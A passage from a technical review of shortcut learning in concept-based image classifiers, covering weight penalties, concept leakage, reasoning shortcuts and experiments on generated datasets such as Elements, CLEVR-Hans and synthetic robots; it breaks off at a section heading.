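Ideally $w_S$ is zero and the other weights are correct. Developers can't delete $S$ because they don't know which of the extra features are shortcuts, so they penalize large weights, hoping that the model will rely on the known concepts instead. Hong and colleagues compare four penalties, written here for one feature of each kind, with $q=\lvert w_U\rvert+\lvert w_S\rvert$.

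| Penalty | Term added to the loss |
|---|---|
| L1 | $q$ |
| L2 | $w_U^2+w_S^2$ |
| EYE | $q+\sqrt{q^2+w_C^2}$ |
| Causal effect | $\lambda_C w_C^2+\lambda_U w_U^2+\lambda_S w_S^2$ |

L1 tends to set many weights to zero, while L2 tends to produce several small weights rather than one large one. EYE (expert yielded estimates) combines the two and is the penalty used in the "concept credible models" that other researchers have tried on medical images. The causal effect penalty is a version of L2 with a separate strength $\lambda$ for each feature. Each $\lambda$ is the inverse of the feature's estimated effect on the label, so a feature with almost no effect is penalized very heavily.

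### Which fit is cheapest

A small example shows what such a penalty does. Let $Y=C+U$ and $S=aC+bU$, with $a$ and $b$ positive. A model can then replace some of $C$ and $U$ with $S$ and still predict every training label exactly. For any number $t$, the weights

$$w_S=t,\qquad w_C=1-at,\qquad w_U=1-bt$$

give zero training error, so the penalty alone decides between them. If L1 applies only to the weights on $U$ and $S$, the cost for $t$ between 0 and $1/b$ is

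$$\lvert 1-bt\rvert+\lvert t\rvert=1+(1-b)\,t$$

When $b$ is below 1, the penalty rises with $t$, so the fit with the smallest penalty has $t=0$ and drops the shortcut. When $b=1$, all these fits have the same penalty. When $b$ is above 1, the penalty falls as $t$ grows until $t=1/b$, where $U$ has no weight left. With $a=0.5$ and $b=1.5$, the fit with the smallest penalty gives $S$ a weight of 2/3, $C$ a weight of 2/3 and $U$ none. Its penalty is 2/3, compared with 1 for the correct fit. The penalty removes $U$, a true cause, because one unit of weight on the shortcut replaces 1.5 units of weight on $U$.

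The value of $a$ does not matter here, since the weight on $C$ is not penalised. It does matter in Proposition 2 of Hong and colleagues, which states when each penalty removes the shortcut completely. For L1, the printed condition amounts to $a+b\le 1$. That condition is correct for a penalty on all three weights, which their proof uses, but their definition of L1 leaves the known concepts unpenalised. With $a=b=0.6$, for example, a penalty on only the weights of $U$ and $S$ removes the shortcut. A penalty on all three weights instead gives a model that uses only the shortcut, because the penalty is 1.67 for $Y=S/0.6$ and 2 for $Y=C+U$.

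In this example, the L2 penalty $(1-bt)^2+t^2$ is lowest when the shortcut's weight is $t=b/(1+b^2)$. This weight is zero only when $b=0$, meaning the shortcut contains nothing of the unmeasured cause. For $b=1.5$, the shortcut gets a weight of 0.46 and the true cause gets 0.31. A causal effect penalty a thousand times as heavy on $S$ as on the other features brings the shortcut's weight below 0.01.

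Hong and colleagues recommend rescaling all variables to the same variance because, they argue, $a+b$ then equals 1. If $C$ and $U$ are uncorrelated, however, $a^2+b^2$ equals 1 instead. The advice still works for a penalty on $U$ and $S$ alone, because $b$ can no longer exceed 1. If $C$ and $U$ have unit variance in the example above, rescaling $S$ reduces $b$ from 1.5 to about 0.95, and the L1 penalty drops the shortcut.

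According to Proposition 1, adding an L1 or EYE penalty can increase the shortcut's weight relative to training without a penalty, whereas adding L2 or the causal effect penalty cannot. The argument about L1 uses a shortcut identical to the unmeasured cause, so training may put all the weight on either. The claim about L2 is too strong. Suppose $Y=U$, and the shortcut $S$ is $U$ plus a little noise. Without a penalty, $S$ gets no weight, because $U$ alone fits perfectly. With L2, the penalty on two weights of about one half is half the penalty on a single weight of one, so the shortcut's weight rises from zero to almost one half. The proof shows that L2 shrinks certain mixtures of the weights on $U$ and $S$, but this does not imply that it shrinks the weight on $S$ alone.

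### Generated numbers, coloured digits and hospital records

Hong and colleagues first tested the penalties on generated numbers, with two known concepts and two unmeasured causes:

$$Y=4C_1-\tfrac12 C_2+U_1+2U_2$$

They made the shortcut in three ways. In the test data, the shortcut was random noise, so any reliance on it caused errors. They measured reliance by feeding the model 100 random values of $S$ and computing the standard deviation of its output.

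| Shortcut in the training data | Penalties that removed reliance in a linear model |
|---|---|
| $1.5C_1-0.5C_2$ | All four |
| $-0.5C_2+U_1+2U_2$ | Causal effect only |
| $Y$ plus noise | Causal effect only |

The middle row shows why rescaling is not always enough. In this row $Y=4C_1+S$, so one shortcut replaces two unmeasured causes. After rescaling, the L1 penalty is about 2.3 for the shortcut and 3 for the two causes together, so L1 put all the weight on the shortcut. L2 and EYE also increased the model's reliance on the shortcut, which for L2 is the opposite of what Proposition 1 states.

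The success of the causal effect penalty is less informative than it looks, because the method did not have to identify the shortcut. Hong and colleagues set the estimated effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, to study the penalty separately from errors in estimating effects. In practice, developers would have to estimate the effects from data in which the shortcut predicts the label.

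Another experiment varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with an unmeasured cause. At a correlation of 0.33, the mean squared error on test data was 0.33 without a penalty, 1.32 with L2 and 4.30 with EYE, but zero with L1. At a correlation of 0.41, the error was 0.24 both with L1 and without a penalty. In a small neural network, the penalties did not work even for a shortcut that depended only on known concepts. This may be because the penalties restricted only the first layer, and later layers can amplify small weights.

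Hong and colleagues ran an image test on Colored-MNIST, where the task is to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, all the low digits were green and all the high ones red, and the test set reversed the colours. Raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the AUROC by nearly 0.9, as the model went from relying almost completely on colour to hardly relying on it. But the features that served as known concepts came from a network trained on digits with random colours, so it had already learned to tell the digits apart without colour. L1, L2 and EYE also left the shortcut features with varied weights, so the good score does not mean that the linear layer ignored them.

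The penalties did less well on the two other datasets. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first or contradicts it, and negation words were the shortcut. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut but also harmed prediction. The last dataset, from the MIMIC hospital records, concerned length of stay in intensive care. Hong and colleagues generated ten shortcuts from the length of stay, and these were hard to suppress. They had no medical list of causes for this dataset, so they counted a variable as a known concept if its correlation with length of stay exceeded 0.1, a rule that could admit a shortcut as easily as a cause.

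### Shortcuts inside the concept scores

The generated data contained the true values of $C$. An image classifier has to predict them, and its predictions may depend on the shortcut. Suppose a detector outputs $\hat C=0.7C+0.3S$. A linear layer with a weight of 1 on $\hat C$ and 0 on $S$ appears to ignore the shortcut, but its output rises by 0.3 for each unit of $S$. The L1 and L2 penalties don't correct this, because they exempt the known concepts.

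Such a detector can arise whenever the shortcut also predicts the concept. This is easier with the usual labels for the Caltech-UCSD bird collection, which Koh and colleagues smoothed by majority vote within each species. If most ravens have black wings, every raven is labelled as having them. The concept label then depends only on the species, so a detector can predict it by recognising the species from any feature, including the background. Attribution maps from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which Sinha and Zhang cite, suggest something similar. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Altering the photographs tests this more directly.

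Leakage is a different problem, because it can occur even if the detector gets every concept right. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both features, so the concepts can't separate them. But a model trained jointly on concepts and labels can score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can then tell them apart by comparing the two scores. This makes the concept loss slightly worse but the label loss much better, so training favours it.

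This requires *soft* scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, rather than *hard* scores, which are either 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compares the two on generated data whose concepts contain no information about the label. A model with soft scores still classified accurately. With hard scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

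On the bird photographs, Havasi and colleagues trained a soft joint model that gave the concepts a hundredth of the label's weight. It predicted the species correctly for 82.1% of the birds but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1%. The individual concept predictions may still have been fairly accurate, since an average accuracy of 94% per concept would produce the same 0.1% if the errors were independent. Interventions gave stronger evidence that the predicted scores carried extra information. When Havasi and colleagues replaced those scores with the true concept values, soft joint models became less accurate because the correction erased that information.

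A hard model predicted all the concepts correctly for 68.0% of the birds and the species correctly for 79.5%. Havasi and colleagues then made each concept prediction depend on the earlier ones, which raised these figures to 81.4% and 81.7%. So part of the apparent need for leakage came from detectors that could not represent correlations between concepts.

Hard scores do not stop a shortcut that the detector itself responds to. If "webbed feet" switches on whenever there is water, rounding the score to 0 or 1 preserves the mistake. Havasi and colleagues treat hard scores as leak-proof, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found leakage there too, though weaker. That work, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), also reports that natural remedies do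 not fully work. The disagreement may be partly due to how the label predictor is trained, since a predictor trained on predicted concepts can learn to exploit their systematic errors, while one trained on the true concepts cannot.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts $\hat C$ contain about the label beyond what the true concepts contain:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C)$$

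$H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. They estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets. On generated data, the estimate usually fell as they reduced the true leakage, although some estimates were negative, which leakage itself cannot be. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler comparison. It ranks the concepts by how weakly their true values correlate with the label, then checks whether the predicted values of the weakest ones classify better than the true values. In its example of leakage, the leaked information is itself a shortcut, because the model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to predict "male".

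Neither measure can rule out reliance on a shortcut. Suppose that webbed feet, water and the label "waterbird" always occur together. The true concept then determines the label, so $H(Y\mid C)$ and the measured leakage are both zero, even if the detector responds only to water.

In some designs the concepts place hardly any restriction on the model. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that if both the concept scores and the label are linear functions, the two steps multiply into one:

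$$W_f(W_c z)=(W_fW_c)\,z$$

If the concept vectors span the whole space of activations $z$, the model can be equivalent to any linear classifier on $z$, including one that relies on a shortcut, whatever the concepts are called. Models of this kind reached over 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with random strings of letters as "concepts". Tapli and colleagues insert a nonlinear layer before the concept scores, so that the model no longer reduces to a single linear classifier on $z$.

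*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck with very little leakage. The model also responded well to corrected concepts, because its training included a loss on the label predicted with all concepts set to their true values. The argument that leakage helps accuracy is convincing. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcut learning easier but regards this as a general problem of neural networks.

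However, the definition of "benign" leakage requires the additional activations to preserve all the information about the label that is in the image but missing from the concepts. If the training set has a spurious correlation, that information can include the shortcut. So although benign leakage keeps the concepts correctable, it doesn't protect the classifier when the correlation changes.

### Several meanings for the same labels

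A model can also achieve high accuracy with concepts that have unintended meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They study neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network recognises concepts and a logical rule turns them into a label. If a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, a network trained only on the decision to stop can confuse the two without making a wrong decision. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules, which allow two concepts to be swapped without violating any constraint.

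*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to bottleneck models, which also learn the rule. In its main example, a model is given two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The model can do this by recording only whether each digit is odd, without identifying which digit it is. For digits from 0 to 4, the paper reports 64 unintended solutions if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it too.

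They also prove that if the count of unintended solutions is zero, every model that fits the training distribution perfectly has concepts with their intended meaning. This means that the concepts match the true ones up to reordering and renaming, and that the label layer reverses those changes before applying the right rule. The theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that spreading probability across concept values gives the label layer no advantage.

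Bortolotti and colleagues trained models on even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs of numbers, and tested them on even–odd pairs. A model can fit the training pairs by recording 1 for odd and 0 for even, then subtracting the second number from the first. This method fails on every test pair. The scores below are F1 scores for the label, where 1 is perfect.

| Training signal besides the label | Seen combinations | Unseen combination |
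|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels alone did not remove the shortcut, because the label layer could still learn the wrong rule from correctly identified digits. Similarly, if a bird classifier's concept list includes both "webbed feet" and "water background" and the two coincide in training, the label layer can use either one.

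In theory, complete concept labels guarantee the right concepts only in a limited sense. Bortolotti and colleagues judge a detector by its average output over the training images that share the same true concepts. If all birds with webbed feet appear on water, a webbed-feet detector that actually detects water passes this test. The guarantee therefore covers confusion among the listed concepts, but not an unlisted background.

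### Perfect confounding

In the extreme case, the shortcut agrees with the right feature in every training image. Let $h_T$ be a rule based on the true feature and $h_S$ one based on the shortcut, and suppose both fit the labels. They give identical predictions on the training data $D$, so for a learner that weighs hypotheses by probability,

$$\frac{P(h_T\mid D)}{P(h_S\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid h_T)}{P(D\mid h_S)}\cdot\frac{P(h_T)}{P(h_S)}=\frac{P(h_T)}{P(h_S)}$$

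The data don't change the odds between the two features, and neither do more images of the same kind or any loss computed from predictions and labels alone. Which feature the learner uses depends on its initial bias, which in neural networks tends to favor the simpler or more available feature. A penalty that treats the two features alike doesn't determine the choice either. In Hong and colleagues' proof with identical $U$ and $S$, L1 could put the weight on either one.

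Concept labels on the same images don't help if the concept always coincides with the shortcut. If the label "webbed feet" matches the presence of water in every image, a detector trained on that label can still learn to detect water instead of feet. Separating the two requires information that the training images and their labels lack. This information can come from other images in which the concept and the shortcut vary separately, such as the randomly coloured digits or the healthy retinas onto which Corbetta and colleagues pasted lesions. A person can also provide it by marking where the concept appears in the image or by stating that a certain feature is irrelevant. A network pre-trained on a large collection of images may provide it too, if that collection doesn't contain the same correlation.

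Most datasets are less extreme. Some, such as Waterbirds, include a few images that conflict with the shortcut. These images favour the right rule, but a network can memorise them instead of learning that rule. Concept labels can also add information when they vary within a class or, as Koh and colleagues argued, recur across many classes.

### Conditions for concept guidance to work

Concept guidance should work best when the listed concepts cover whatever the shortcut stands in for, because the classifier then loses nothing by dropping the shortcut. If important causes are missing from the list, developers need to identify the shortcut and act against it specifically. A reliance penalty can act against an identified shortcut without requiring a complete list of wanted concepts.

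The concept detectors must also learn from examples in which the concept appears without the shortcut, or the shortcut without the concept. Using hard concept scores, or fitting the label predictor to the true concepts, gives the predictor little chance to use extra information hidden in the scores, as long as no residual predictor bypasses the concepts. If the concept list includes both a wanted and an unwanted concept, the training images must include some in which only one of them is present, or a person must set the unwanted concept's weight to zero.

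Removing a shortcut can still increase error on data that resembles the training set. Take $Y=C+U$ and $S=0.5C+1.5U$ again, with $C$ and $U$ uncorrelated and of unit variance, and suppose that the classifier has no access to $U$. If it uses both $C$ and the shortcut $S$, it predicts $Y$ perfectly in training. If $S$ then becomes random noise of the same variance, the classifier's mean squared error rises to 2.2, worse than the 2.0 it would get by always predicting the average. A classifier that uses only $C$ has an error of 1.0 in both settings.

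## Experiments on fully generated images

Researchers can rarely tell from photographs whether a concept list is complete or whether a detector responds to the concept itself, because nobody has recorded everything that each photograph shows. Some therefore generate their images with a program. The program's settings describe each image completely, and a researcher can change one of them, such as the texture of a square, without changing anything else. If the network's predictions then change, the texture must be the reason.

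### Elements

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced a generated dataset called Elements. In the standard version, each image is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects. Each object is a square, circle, triangle, plus or cross in one of six colours, and its texture is solid, spotted or diagonally striped. Size, brightness and position also vary. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangle", and one image can belong to several. A network can't detect a striped triangle by checking for stripes and a triangle separately, because they may belong to different objects among the four.

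The program generates an image in 0.004 seconds. CLEVR, an older generator that renders three-dimensional scenes, takes about four seconds per image, so a thousand images take more than an hour with CLEVR and four seconds with the program. Speed matters because every new link between a shortcut and a label requires a new training set.

Nicolson and colleagues used Elements to test whether a concept vector represents only the concept it is named after. They trained networks on three versions of the data and compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle" using cosine similarity. The vectors had no positive association when colour and shape were independent, and a small one when only triangles could be red. When red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

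According to the sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues, red raises the score for "striped triangle" in the second version, even though that class is not defined by colour. Nicolson and colleagues call this result misleading. They think the network is unlikely to have used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle. However, every red object in that version is a triangle, so a network could use red as evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. An image of a red striped square would settle the question, but that version contains none.

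### How LCRReg works

Corbetta and colleagues first tested LCRReg on Elements. Their method pulls a network's activations toward wanted concepts. Its name refers to regularisation with latent concept representations, which are concept vectors and related constructions.

The method starts with example images for each wanted concept, which are easy to make with a generator. For "red", Nicolson and colleagues generate images in which all four objects are red and contrast them with random images. Retinal photographs take more work because Corbetta and colleagues have to paste lesion patches into healthy images. When they took the patches for each example from only one annotated image, a linear classifier could hardly separate examples from counterexamples in the network's activations. The classifier separated them much better when the patches came from five images, and better still with ten.

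Next, the examples are passed through the network and a vector is computed at a chosen layer. Corbetta and colleagues compare four versions. Two are familiar, the classifier's normal (which they call a filter-CAV) and the difference of means (a pattern-CAV). The third, a regression concept vector, uses a graded score rather than a yes-or-no label, such as the share of pixels that the concept covers. The fourth, a concept activation region, has a curved boundary and therefore no single direction.

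Training then minimises the sum

$$\beta\,L_{\text{label}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{l\in T}D(z_l,\Pi_l z_l)$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen layers and $D$ is the cosine distance between the activations and their projection onto the concept space, as before. Since the projection is orthogonal, $\langle z,\Pi z\rangle=\lVert\Pi z\rVert^2$, and the distance simplifies to

$$D=1-\frac{\lVert\Pi z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

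Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first responds to squares and the second to stripes, and a striped square produces $z=(3,4)$. If the vector for "square" is $(1,0)$, the projection is $(3,0)$ and the distance is $1-3/5=0.4$. The table compares this vector with a mixed one, which could result if most squares in the example images have stripes.

| Activations (square, stripes) | Distance with vector (1, 0) | Distance with vector (1, 1) |
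|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| (4, 3) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| (5, 0) | 0.00 | 0.29 |

With the clean vector, the loss falls as the network responds less to stripes, but with the mixed vector, a network that ignores stripes has a higher loss than one that responds to both features.

Multiplying all activations by the same number leaves the distance unchanged. This is why Corbetta and colleagues prefer it to the plain distance between $z$ and its projection, which a network could halve by halving all its activations. The sign doesn't matter either, since $(-3,4)$ also gives 0.4. The loss weakens every direction outside the concept space, including useful ones that nobody listed. If the list contained both "square" and "stripes", the concept space would be the whole plane and the loss would always be zero. Real layers have far more activations than listed concepts, but each added concept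 vector still loosens the constraint.

Concept activation regions need a different loss, which can also be used with filter-CAVs. It is meant to penalise activations near the classifier's boundary, with a penalty that shrinks exponentially with distance. The printed formula has a minus sign, presumably a misprint, that would reward closeness to the boundary instead.

### Squares with stripes

In their main experiment, Corbetta and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network pre-trained on photographs, to detect whether an image contains a square. All the squares in the 300 training images had diagonal stripes, but the 1,000 test images did not have this correlation. The added loss acted on a single layer in the network's last block. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with newly generated data and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the individual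 classes.

No training image shows a square without stripes, so the network can't learn from the labels that such a square counts. It has to learn this from the concept examples or its pre-training.

Three harder variants involved detecting two shapes, counting from zero to four squares, and identifying which of three shapes were present. LCRReg was more accurate than ordinary training on all four tasks. With the cosine loss, the improvements were statistically significant at the 1% level for pattern-CAVs and regression concept vectors. The boundary losses were slightly less effective, and their relative benefit shrank as the tasks became more complex. The gains were largest on the original task, the only one for which the researchers had tuned the settings.

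Training worked best with a large weight on the concept loss from the first epoch. Computing the concept vectors once, at the start, worked better than recomputing them during training, which caused instability. Corbetta and colleagues attribute the instability to the changing target. Computing the vectors once may also help because the initial vectors are cleaner, as the network has not yet learned from images in which squares and stripes appear together. The researchers later used the same settings on retinal images with planted markers.

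The experiments also compared three training schedules. Keeping the loss weights constant worked about as well as gradually shifting weight from the label loss to the concept loss ($p=0.76$). A three-stage schedule was significantly worse ($p<0.0001$). It trained the network first on the labels, then on the concept loss alone, and finally on the labels again, updating only the later layers. This separation was meant to keep shortcut information out of the concept representation. The schedule may have done worse because the concept loss alone does not require the network to tell any two images apart. If every image produced the same activations along the concept vector, this loss would be zero, and the last stage could not recover the lost information.

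These results show that LCRReg can reduce the damage from a known shortcut, but not how much of the gain comes from the named concept. The loss weakens stripes along with everything else outside the concept space, so a natural control would be to train with random vectors. Another would be to train on squares without stripes, since extra examples of squares might help any network with only 300 training images. Corbetta and colleagues report neither control for Elements.

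### CLEVR-Hans

In an earlier dataset, CLEVR-Hans, the shortcut is a property of the object the network should recognise. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) made the dataset with the CLEVR generator for *Right for the Right Concept*. The smaller version has three classes, each with 3,000 training images and 750 test images.

| Class | Definition | Shortcut in training and validation |
|---|---|---|
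| 1 | Large cube and large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | Small metal cube and small sphere | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | None |

In the test set, the large cube has a random colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. Stammer and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with a two-part model. The first part lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second predicts the class from that list. They also trained both models with simulated human feedback. For the ordinary network, the feedback marked the relevant objects in each picture, and an extra loss moved the attribution map toward them. For the two-part model, the feedback marked the attributes that belong to the class definition. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

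| Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary network with feedback on objects | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Two-part model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Two-part model with feedback on attributes | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Feedback on the objects hardly helped, because an attribution map that highlights the cube doesn't show whether the network is using its shape or its colour. Feedback on attributes can distinguish the two, and it raised test accuracy by almost ten points.

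The two-part model was 11 points better than the ordinary network even without feedback, but the concepts may not be the only reason. Stammer and colleagues had trained its first part on the original CLEVR images with full attribute labels, so it had seen large cubes in many colours before the experiment began. The second part, which predicts the label, still learned to rely on grey, so accurate concepts did not prevent it from using the wrong ones. This agrees with a finding by Bortolotti and colleagues for pairs of digits.

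The simulated feedback also made the task easier, since it contained the true class definitions. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) supplies the definitions directly, as logic programs, so the model doesn't have to learn them from the skewed images. The model reached more than 98% on every part of the three-class dataset.

A person who discovers a shortcut may know only that one attribute is irrelevant. Stammer and colleagues tested this case with a single rule that penalised any influence of the colour grey. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the three classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The rule therefore added nearly as many errors in those two classes as it removed from class 1. Overall accuracy also varied considerably between runs, with a standard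 deviation of 6.5 points.

In a version with seven classes, the ordinary network reached 84.5% on the test set without any feedback. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the colour grey has less influence in this version because large grey cubes also appear in more images of other classes. Koh and colleagues make a similar argument about concepts that many classes share.

### Concept Distillation

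Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, change an ordinary network without giving it a bottleneck. They take a network that has already learned the task and fine-tune it for a few epochs with an added concept loss

$$\left|\frac{\langle\nabla L(z),v\rangle}{\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right|$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $v$ the vector of an unwanted concept. This is close to the reliance penalty of Fel and colleagues, except that it depends only on the direction of the gradient. A network cannot lower it by making all its gradients smaller. Subtracting this term from 1 gives a loss that makes the network more sensitive to a wanted concept.

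To apply the method at an intermediate layer, Gupta and colleagues replace the classification loss with the average squared distance between an image's activations and the centres $P_1,\dots,P_K$ of clusters from its class:

$$L_p=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert z-P_k\rVert^2$$

At that layer, the gradient of $L_p$ is $2(z-\bar P)$, where $\bar P$ is the average of the centres. If the concept loss uses this gradient, as the formulas suggest, it compares an image only with the average of its own class. If every handwritten zero is the same shade of red, no zero differs from the class average in colour, so the loss has no colour difference to correct. The loss would act on differences in shade within a class but could miss a shortcut that is constant in each class.

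Gupta and colleagues worry that a small, biased network may associate a concept with the wrong features, so they take the concept vectors from a teacher, a larger network named DINO that was trained on many more images. They train a small autoencoder to translate the teacher's activations into those of the student, the network they want to correct. They compute the vectors from the translated activations of 50 to 150 concept images. But the autoencoder is trained to match the student's activations, and a perfect match would reproduce the student's mistaken associations, so the teacher can help only where the match is imperfect.

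The method improved accuracy on two datasets of handwritten digits with planted shortcuts, colour in one and grey patches in the other. Gupta and colleagues also introduced TextureMNIST, where the shortcut is texture. The digits in these datasets are real handwriting, so only the shortcuts are artificial.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

Generated images are still uncommon in research on concept bottleneck models. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers published since 2020. Of these, 72 use the Caltech-UCSD bird photographs (CUB), and 22 use the next most common dataset, a collection of animal photographs. The bird data have noisy and missing concept labels, and it is unclear what practical purpose correcting a concept would serve. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built two generators.

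The first generates images of fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Nine body parts vary, including ten kinds of feet and six kinds of hands, giving 7,680 different robots. A known formula gives the probability that a robot is a Glorp based on its body parts. In the main experiments, a round head, round body, closed mouth, antennae and triangular ears each count equally toward Glorp, pointy feet count more, and knees and elbows count against it. Researchers can change this formula, how often each robot appears, how finely the concepts divide the body parts, and how many concept labels are wrong or missing. They can also lower the resolution until some parts become unrecognisable.

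The second generator draws completed Sudoku boards with printed and handwritten digits. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that unit contains every digit exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true. Researchers can vary the resolution, handwriting, pencil marks, grid lines and board size, and flip some of the training labels. Small errors in detecting the concepts add up. If each of the 27 detectors errs independently 1% of the time, the probability that at least one is wrong on a valid board is $1-0.99^{27}$, or about 24%.

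Both benchmarks measure the benefit of letting a person correct the concepts. For robots, the measure is *gain*, the accuracy of the corrected concept model minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. For Sudoku, a model may leave uncertain boards to a person, and the measure is

$$\text{WorkSaved}=\text{share of boards labelled}-\text{average share of concepts checked}$$

with a target accuracy of 99% on the boards that the model labels.

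On the robots, the ordinary network reached 88%. A standard bottleneck model trained on the concepts in the true formula reached 84.5%. This rose to 92.0% after a perfect expert corrected all the concepts of the robots whose label a correction was likely to change. Without corrections, none of the three newer designs beat the ordinary network either. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from the expert's corrections, not from training on concepts.

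Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the concept "pointy feet" with six specific kinds of feet, the only ones in the training images. In the test set, 40% of the robots had one of four new kinds. With every concept corrected, the standard model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. The new kinds of feet weren't on the concept list, so an expert couldn't correct them. Newer designs pass additional image information to the label predictor, but they did not beat the ordinary network either. In one of them, a probe recovered the foot shape of robots with new kinds of feet almost perfectly, but the label predictor made little use of this information.

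Automatically chosen or labelled concepts led to a different failure. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, the bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after its concept predictions were replaced with the true values. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues instead rounded the models' own concept predictions to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have relied on extra information in the unrounded scores, the leakage that Havasi and colleagues described.

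The benefit of corrections also depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have produced, but the language model's produced only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

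On Sudoku, the standard bottleneck model saved 79.8% of the work without human checks, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary network. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that splitting the task into constraints makes it easier. But the models differ in more than their use of concepts, because the bottleneck model's design already groups the cells into rows, columns and blocks, while the ordinary network has to learn these groups. Checking up to three concepts on each deferred board raised the saving to 81.9%, but checking as many as needed lowered it to 74.5%, because the extra checks took more work than they saved. At a fifth of the resolution, the saving without checks fell to 58.8%.

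None of these demonstrations tests a shortcut. The robots' colours carry no information about their type, and an unfamiliar kind of foot is a gap in the training data rather than a misleading correlation. Leakage could let a shortcut affect predictions, but these images contain no shortcut. A researcher could easily add one with the robot generator. Hands appear in the images but are not in the main formula or the concept list, so the researcher could make round hands common among Glorps in training and rare among them in the test set, then measure how far accuracy falls.

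### Separable, complete and correctly labelled concepts

Generated images make concept guidance easier than it is likely to be in practice. The class definition in CLEVR-Hans mentions every attribute that matters, so a model loses nothing by ignoring the rest. Doctors have no such definition for most diseases. The results on robots with unfamiliar feet show how much worse a model can perform when one concept is missing.

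The program also labels each concept without error. Skirzyński and colleagues tested automatic labels on Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which clinicians labelled seven concepts. With the clinicians' labels, correcting every concept raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. With automatic labels, correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 68.8%, and correcting only one or two lowered it by seven to ten points.

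Concepts are also harder to separate in medical images. In the Elements layers that Nicolson and colleagues analysed, a linear classifier recognised the shapes with more than 93% accuracy. They also tested a network trained to detect melanoma, where accuracy for clinical concepts was only 50–65% against random images and 60–75% against images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. Accuracy was 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which are potential shortcuts. A loss that pulls this network toward clinical concepts would therefore use rather unreliable vectors, much worse than the one available for penalising reliance on the ruler.

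## Bottleneck models tested on altered photographs

Photographs lack the complete labels of generated images, but researchers can still add a known shortcut by changing the background. Koh and colleagues did this with photographs of birds in the paper that introduced concept bottleneck models, and the bottleneck models relied on the background less than an ordinary network did. Later researchers altered parts of the birds instead, and their results were less favourable to the concept detectors.

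### TravelingBirds

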